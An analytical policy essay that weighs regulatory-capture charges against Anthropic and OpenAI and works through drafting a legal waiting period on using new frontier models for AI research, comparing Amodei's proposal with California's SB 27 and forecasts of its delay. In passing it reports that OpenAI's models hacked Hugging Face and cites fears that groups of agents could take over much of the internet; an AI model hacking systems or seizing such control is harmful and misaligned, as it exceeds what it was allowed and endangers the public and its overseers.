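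Independent evaluators have found the two companies' policies similar and not very good. In July 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 33% for risk management, and rated no company better than "weak". The Future of Life Institute's broader safety index, published the same month, gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C. Both ratings predate Anthropic's rewrite, so they can't show whether the rewrite made its policy better or worse.

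### Who gains from a rule

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said that it was damaging start-ups. Brian Merchant also thinks Anthropic wants to capture its regulator, but for nearly the opposite reason: he expects the company's draft bill to require it "to do very, very little" while reducing the political will for stronger laws. Both could be right about a rule that burdens small companies with paperwork but rarely stops a model.

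Sacks's version depends on fixed costs. Suppose an annual audit costs $4 million for a developer of any size. The table compares three invented companies. In the last column, the two above the threshold share the cost of their audits in proportion to revenue.

| Annual revenue | Everyone pays for an audit | Only companies above $500 million pay | The same threshold, with costs shared by revenue |
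|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $4 million (0.016% of revenue) | $4 million (0.016%) | $7.8 million (0.03%) |
| $600 million | $4 million (0.7%) | $4 million (0.7%) | $0.2 million (0.03%) |
| $100 million | $4 million (4%) | Nothing | Nothing |

Without a threshold, the smallest company pays 250 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest. If it has a 10% profit margin, the audit costs 40% of its profit. The threshold removes this burden, but a company whose revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million suddenly owes $4 million. Sharing the costs by revenue removes the burden and most of this jump. Critics would have more reason to suspect a large developer that supports audits but opposes any such sharing than one that merely supports audits.

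Audits probably don't keep new companies out of frontier AI. A $4 million audit is only 0.4% of the $1 billion in yearly research spending that would bring a developer under Anthropic's proposal. Safeguards can cost far more. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The extra computing grows with use, so its cost falls on large and small companies in roughly the same proportion. Engineering the monitoring system is closer to a fixed cost, which would take up a much larger share of a small company's budget.

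If Congress required every frontier model to have safeguards like Anthropic's current protections against weapons misuse, developers of open-weight models might be unable to comply, however much they spent. Those protections include filters on what users can ask and restrictions on who gets access. A company can run these on its own servers, but it can't make them work on a copy that someone has downloaded and altered. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold wouldn't help an open-weight developer whose revenue was above it.

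Economists call one version of this strategy raising rivals' costs. A company that already pays for a safeguard gains when the law makes its competitors pay too, but the public also gains if the safeguard is worth having. For example, a law requiring all developers to protect model weights as well as Anthropic does would benefit Anthropic commercially, and it would also benefit anyone who might be harmed by a stolen model. To make the capture argument, a critic must also show that a cheaper or fairer rule would protect people equally well.

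### When motive is evidence

Suspicion of a company's motives can lead a critic to misread its proposal. Merchant writes that Anthropic's draft would "presumably" insulate the company from liability, but the draft leaves states' court-made liability law in place. He also reads its threshold of 50 deaths as legal permission to risk killing dozens of people, but the threshold limits only when the government could block a model. A company that killed 49 people could still face lawsuits and prosecution. The clause does deserve criticism for setting such a high bar for intervention, regardless of who wrote it.

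An argument can also be sound when an interested party makes it. OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 cited Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, who had written to Wiener two weeks earlier opposing the bill (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Her district is in the Bay Area, so she wasn't entirely disinterested either. But a critic who dismisses the case for federal regulation because OpenAI makes it still has to address her arguments.

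Developers also have information that legislators need, such as Anthropic's account of its failed thresholds. Its models had passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. A long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anyone drafting a capability trigger should plan for inconclusive results. The ambiguity also suits Anthropic, which used it to justify a more flexible policy, so the sensible response is to ask for the test data and let other researchers check it.

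A company's motives matter most where the public has to trust the company. If a clause lets a developer decide whether its own safeguards are "sufficient", the developer's record is direct evidence of how it will use that freedom. The developer's character matters much less if an agency makes the decision using a published test.

Missing detail is weaker evidence, because honest authors leave things out too. It becomes stronger when the gaps serve the company's interests. Khan found that OpenAI's blueprint is detailed on preemption but thin on the federal tests. That imbalance is more suspicious than vagueness throughout would be.

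The strongest evidence of a company's sincerity is what it does when someone tries to enact its idea. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts with a 50% belief that a company is insincere about audits. If 90% of insincere companies and 70% of sincere ones would publish a vague paper, then such a paper should raise that belief only to 56%. If instead 60% of insincere companies and 15% of sincere ones would oppose a workable audit bill, then opposition should raise it from 50% to 80%. A sincere supporter of audits might still oppose a badly written bill, so the company's stated reasons matter, and it should offer amendments along with its objections.

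By the same reasoning, a company's actions against its own interests should count in its favour. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its own models had hacked Hugging Face, so a stronger law would cover the kind of incident it had just had. OpenAI was probably trying in part to repair its reputation. But the request is public, and legislators can hold the company to it by sending it draft wording and asking for a yes or no.

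They could do the same with the three federal bills from December. Each developer could state, clause by clause, what it would accept as written, change or oppose. A company that wants audits but rejects every proposed audit clause should be able to write one it would support.

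## A worked example: writing a limit on the pace of AI development into law

In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to "pace" the frontier, and Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Nadella agreed within hours, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). They could agree easily because nobody had said what pacing would require. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) wrote of pacing on 18 November that "no one knows what that means" and that the answer would eventually have to include bill text. Twelve days later Amodei proposed a specific rule, under which a developer that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

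### Three steps and five principles

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in September. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that hacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

1. Each developer takes in embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do at once.
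2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Readers can compare his later numbers with that target.

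The November essay, which Amodei calls an early outline, has five principles for legislation:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
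- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer has to admit them.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** This is the waiting period.
- **Pacing the frontier.** An agency blocks models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

In a second post, Parekh observes that the testing and pacing principles together come close to requiring a licence to train. They would also depend on judgements about danger that nobody can yet make reliably. The waiting period depends on fewer of them, so it is the best candidate for drafting into law.

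### The eight questions again

In early December, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which includes a waiting period. The table compares that waiting period with the sentence in which Amodei proposes his. The details of the bill come from *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who work with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors.

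| Question | Amodei's sentence | SB 27 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Implied: frontier developers | Developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| What must they do? | Not use the new model to improve future frontier models | Use the new model only to train it further, evaluate it, serve customers, or work on safety and security |
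| What is the trigger? | "Significantly greater capabilities" | Any change to the weights of a model above 10²⁵ operations |
| How would anyone measure it? | No answer | Partly: developers publish reports on capabilities and computing use |
| Who checks? | No answer | Independent verifiers of those reports, from October 2028 |
| Who can stop the activity? | No answer, though the testing principle lets the government block internal use | A court, if the attorney general asks |
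| What follows a breach? | No answer | A daily fine of $1 million or a percentage of global revenue, whichever is higher |
| Which authority and budget? | A "qualified agency" that could lengthen the wait | State law, enforced by the attorney general |

Becker's SB 27 is much more complete and supplies most of what Amodei omits, but it leaves blank the percentage for fines and the length of the wait. Amodei does supply the number missing from the bill.

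An invented rule that combines them and fills the remaining gaps might read as follows:

1. A developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research must register each new frontier model with CAISI.
2. For 60 days after registration, only named staff may use the model inside the company, and only for testing, safety or security. The same limits apply to contractors who do research for the developer.
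3. Changing the weights starts a new wait for the changed version. The developer may keep using any version that has finished its wait.
4. The developer logs every use of the model, and its evaluators can read the logs at any time.
5. CAISI can extend the wait by 30 days at a time, up to 180 days in all, if an evaluator reports an unresolved safety problem. It must publish its reasons, and the developer can appeal to a court.
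6. For each day of early use, the developer pays 0.1% of its annual revenue and waits two extra days before using its next model.
7. A smaller developer must also comply if its model outperforms the best registered model that has finished its wait.

### Which models would have to wait

"Much stronger" is hard to define. One possible measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its tasks, mostly in software, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

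Suppose the law applied only to models with a time horizon at least 50% longer than that of the last model to finish its wait. At METR's rate, developers would take about 64 days to make that much progress. They could therefore immediately use models up to about two months more advanced than the last one to finish its wait, which would undo much of a 60-day wait. A threshold of 10% would reduce this lead to 15 days, but tests probably can't detect such small differences reliably.

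Each new model has to be compared with the last model that finished its wait, as annawang (2026) proposes in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong. If each model were compared with its immediate predecessor, a developer could make five improvements of 10% each, for a total gain of 61%, without ever triggering a 50% threshold.

SB 27 avoids the problem by starting a wait whenever the weights change. This covers many trivial updates, but it does little harm because the developer can keep working with the previous version. The invented rule copies SB 27 for that reason. The main exception should be for emergencies. If a harmful model were already causing damage and the developer had just trained one that could counter it, annawang would let an auditor release that version early for that purpose only.

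### Which uses the wait would bar

The rule would clearly prohibit asking the new model to design its successor's training run, and clearly allow asking it to look for holes in the company's own security. Other uses are harder to classify, such as developing a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully. This is safety research, but it also makes the model more useful and may help the company build a better one. If the law lets developers use a new model for anything they call safety work, they will label much ordinary research that way.

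Amodei points out that developers have for years used AI for mundane jobs such as filtering data and speeding up the arithmetic on their chips. Those jobs also improve future models, so his sentence, taken literally, would bar a new model from doing them. That seems acceptable for 60 days, since the old model can keep doing them.

A narrow list of permitted users is easier to check than a list of permitted purposes. An evaluator can see that someone from the training team logged in, but would struggle to decide whether that person's 400 questions were about safety. The hypothetical rule therefore limits both users and purposes. It would be a minor inconvenience for an accountant who wanted the new model to help with payroll.

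SB 27 lets developers sell a model to customers during the wait, which creates another way around it. Lifland and colleagues worry that start-ups could do AI research with the new model and that the results would reach its developer. Covering contractors would keep a developer from hiring a start-up to do this research, but not from reading what an independent start-up published or buying the start-up a month later.

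The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants the 60 days to start only when the developer releases the model to the public, according to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026). He argues that using a model to build its successor is riskier than releasing it, so a developer that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model shouldn't use it to build the next one. The logic is good, but the rule would give developers a reason to release models early to start the 60 days. It would also need to require an evaluation before release.

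### How an outsider would detect a breach

annawang's proposal has the developer file a hash of each version with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, and changing any of them produces a different one. The 60 days would start when the developer filed it, so the developer would have a reason to file promptly. If the company's servers then recorded the hash of every model they ran, an evaluator could compare the dates and find any use that came too early.

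The developer would still control the servers, so evaluators would have to recompute some hashes themselves and look for machines missing from the records. They would also need to talk to staff. An engineer could ask the new model for an idea during a legitimate safety test and mention it to a colleague at lunch, and no log would record it. Protecting and paying whistleblowers would probably catch more of these leaks than better software would.

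SB 27 is weak on verification. Its limits take effect on 1 April 2027, but independent verification of developers' reports would not begin until 18 months later. Lifland and colleagues note that the regulator would have no power to audit in the meantime.

The fine may also be too low. At $1 million a day, using a model 60 days early would cost $60 million, less than one day's revenue for a company that earns $25 billion a year. Under the invented rule, a daily fine of 0.1% of annual revenue would bring the total to $1.5 billion. The two extra days of waiting may deter a rich company more than the fine, because they cancel out the time it gained.

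### Who could lengthen the wait

Amodei would let an agency increase the wait "substantially". If the law set no maximum, the agency could stop a model by extending its wait forever, without meeting any of the conditions that apply to an ordinary order. The invented rule therefore limits the wait to 180 days. To stop the model for longer, the government would have to use its power to block it and defend the decision in court.

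annawang would start with a wait of 10 days and perhaps lengthen it to 90 over time, because more capable models have problems that take longer to find, such as how large groups of agents behave or how a model behaves when it works for weeks.

States could also go further than federal law if Congress let them. Amodei now argues that they should be free to do so in most areas, with federal law as "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). This is a considerable change from Anthropic's October draft bill, and Mowshowitz, who had attacked that draft, strongly agreed with the new position.

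### Small and foreign developers

SB 27 doesn't restrict models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues consider this one of its two main weaknesses, because training methods are improving so quickly that a new model below the threshold could probably outperform the older, larger models allowed after a wait of several months. A developer could do its research with small models and never wait. The last clause of the invented rule is meant to prevent this by using performance instead of computing power as the measure. The rule needs a similar sentence for small models made by large developers.

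A US law could make foreign developers observe the wait as a condition of selling in the United States, but it couldn't reach a Chinese company that used its model only at home. The smaller the American lead, the more this matters. According to Parekh, Amodei says that US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A 60-day wait that delayed US developers by about four months in total, as one estimate below suggests, would use up a third to two thirds of a lead that size. A wait several times longer would use up all of it unless China slowed down too.

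### How much time the wait would buy

A 14-day wait is about 13% of METR's doubling time, a 60-day wait is 55% and a 90-day wait is 82%. These percentages measure only how outdated the developer's best permitted model would be. After 60 days of progress at that rate, its time horizon would be about 69% as long as the newest model's. Researchers would keep working with it, and the company would keep running experiments and training, so the 55% figure doesn't mean that a 60-day wait would cut the pace of progress by half.

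If research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *W* days delays the work by *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days. A 60-day wait delays the work by 10 days if the new model makes research 20% faster, and by 30 days if it doubles the speed. The delay approaches the full 60 days only if research would nearly stop without the new model.

These delays add up over several generations of models, and each late model makes the next one later. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, both estimated the total delay using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress.

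| Wait | Share of a METR doubling | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 13% | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 55% to 82% | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

For his figures on the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. A law limited to "significantly" stronger models would achieve less. His figures are medians with a wide spread.

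Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals in their current form would not provide the extra year or two he hoped for. That seems right about the 60-day wait, but it is less clear for the whole package, since an agency could lengthen the wait or block a model under the other principles, and nobody knows how often it would.

The underlying forecasts are also very uncertain. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a similar model but assumed that AI improves slowly at judging whether a promising test result has real value. The model predicts that AI will outperform top experts starting in February 2029. With the AI Futures Project's assumption of faster improvement, it predicts June 2027. Changing this one assumption moves the date by 20 months, several times the effect of the wait.

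### What Anthropic has done, and what binds it

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait for each model that advances the frontier, during which it still allows safety and security work. It has also delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. The extra time has helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

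Lifland estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The figure is low because he assumes that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the run that starts in January will benefit from six more weeks of ideas. The estimate also leaves out the delay's purpose, which was to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. If the delay prevented a theft of the weights, that would be far more valuable than postponing dangerous capabilities by three days.

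Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is describing how much six weeks hurts Anthropic, while Lifland is describing how much it helps everyone else, so both could be right. Investors didn't seem worried. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened.

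No law requires Anthropic to keep to any of these steps. Parekh notes that Amodei describes them as experiments, not permanent commitments, and Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes "to formalize" them over time. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who could sue if it secretly used a model on the third day and had misled them about something that affected the share price. But Anthropic could openly end an experiment at any time.

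The developer could make the 14 days more binding without waiting for Congress by writing them into its published safety framework, which California can enforce under SB 53. The fines are small, but a public promise with some legal force would be easier to believe than an experiment.

### Objections from both directions

David Sacks said in August that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", according to Fortune (2026). The DMV is the state office that licenses drivers, and Americans associate it with long queues. The comparison fits the pacing principle much better than it fits a fixed wait, because the principle would require an agency to judge each model, while a fixed wait ends by itself. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". Amodei had replied to earlier charges of this kind that Anthropic tries very hard to slow frontier companies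 while giving smaller competitors an advantage. The wait is consistent with that, since a company well behind the frontier could use its best model immediately.

Terry, writing in *National Review*, described the essay as another request that the government impose Amodei's "own proposed regulations on all frontier AI companies". That is accurate, but a waiting period that applied only to Anthropic would mostly help its rivals.

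Safety advocates object that the wait is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that Anthropic would reach the point of no return after six more generations of models, so waiting 14 days for each would delay it by 84 days. He meant the figure to be devastating, though it is more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate because he generously assumed no progress during the waits. His main objection, a moral one, is that a company that might be about to destroy the world should slow down regardless of what its competitors do, and Anthropic won't adopt even the 60 days on its own.

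Anthropic would presumably answer that a careful developer that falls behind loses its influence over the others. This argument has some force if the wait sets the developer back two months and the lead is only a few months. It is weaker against a wait of, say, 30 days, which Anthropic could probably tolerate.

Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. They disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is, which can't be settled by drafting the law better.

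### Other ways to write the limit

A cap on computing power would limit the share of a developer's computing that goes to frontier research. SB 27 includes a cap, but the percentage is still blank. Lifland and colleagues want both a cap and a waiting period, because they expect the cap to slow research immediately and the waiting period to matter more once AI does most of the research. Amodei suggested a cap in September, but now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. A cap is easier to check than a judgement about safety, but SB 27 would let each developer choose how to count its computing, so a developer could pick a method that understates the share it uses for frontier research.

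On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit. Developers would share limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and would raise them only as safeguards were shown to work. Parekh found no waiting period, government role or enforcement in the proposal, so it is much closer to a vague idea than Amodei's proposed waiting period is.

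The developers could also agree on a limit among themselves. Five state legislators who sponsored the California, New York and Illinois laws asked for this on 3 September, nine days before Amodei's first essay. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier developers to set up immediately a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. The legislators did not regard it as a substitute for legislation, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

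A joint agreement would address Anthropic's reason for not going beyond 14 days, because its rivals would wait too. The legislators left the developers to decide how long any wait would last, what would count as a breach and what the penalty would be. The government would probably have to approve the agreement because of antitrust law. A developer could still withdraw, perhaps just after training a model good enough to make leaving worthwhile.

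Under the SAFE AI Act, the draft bill described earlier, CAISI could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It could presumably impose a waiting period, a cap or a better kind of limit, and change it as the evidence improved. That flexibility is useful because the estimates vary so much. But the act has an 18-month delay, so even if Congress passed it in March 2027, CAISI couldn't set its first limit until September 2028. Lifland and his co-authors all have median forecasts of 2027 for AI that fully automates AI research. If they are even roughly right, Congress would need to put a temporary waiting period in the act itself and let CAISI replace it later.
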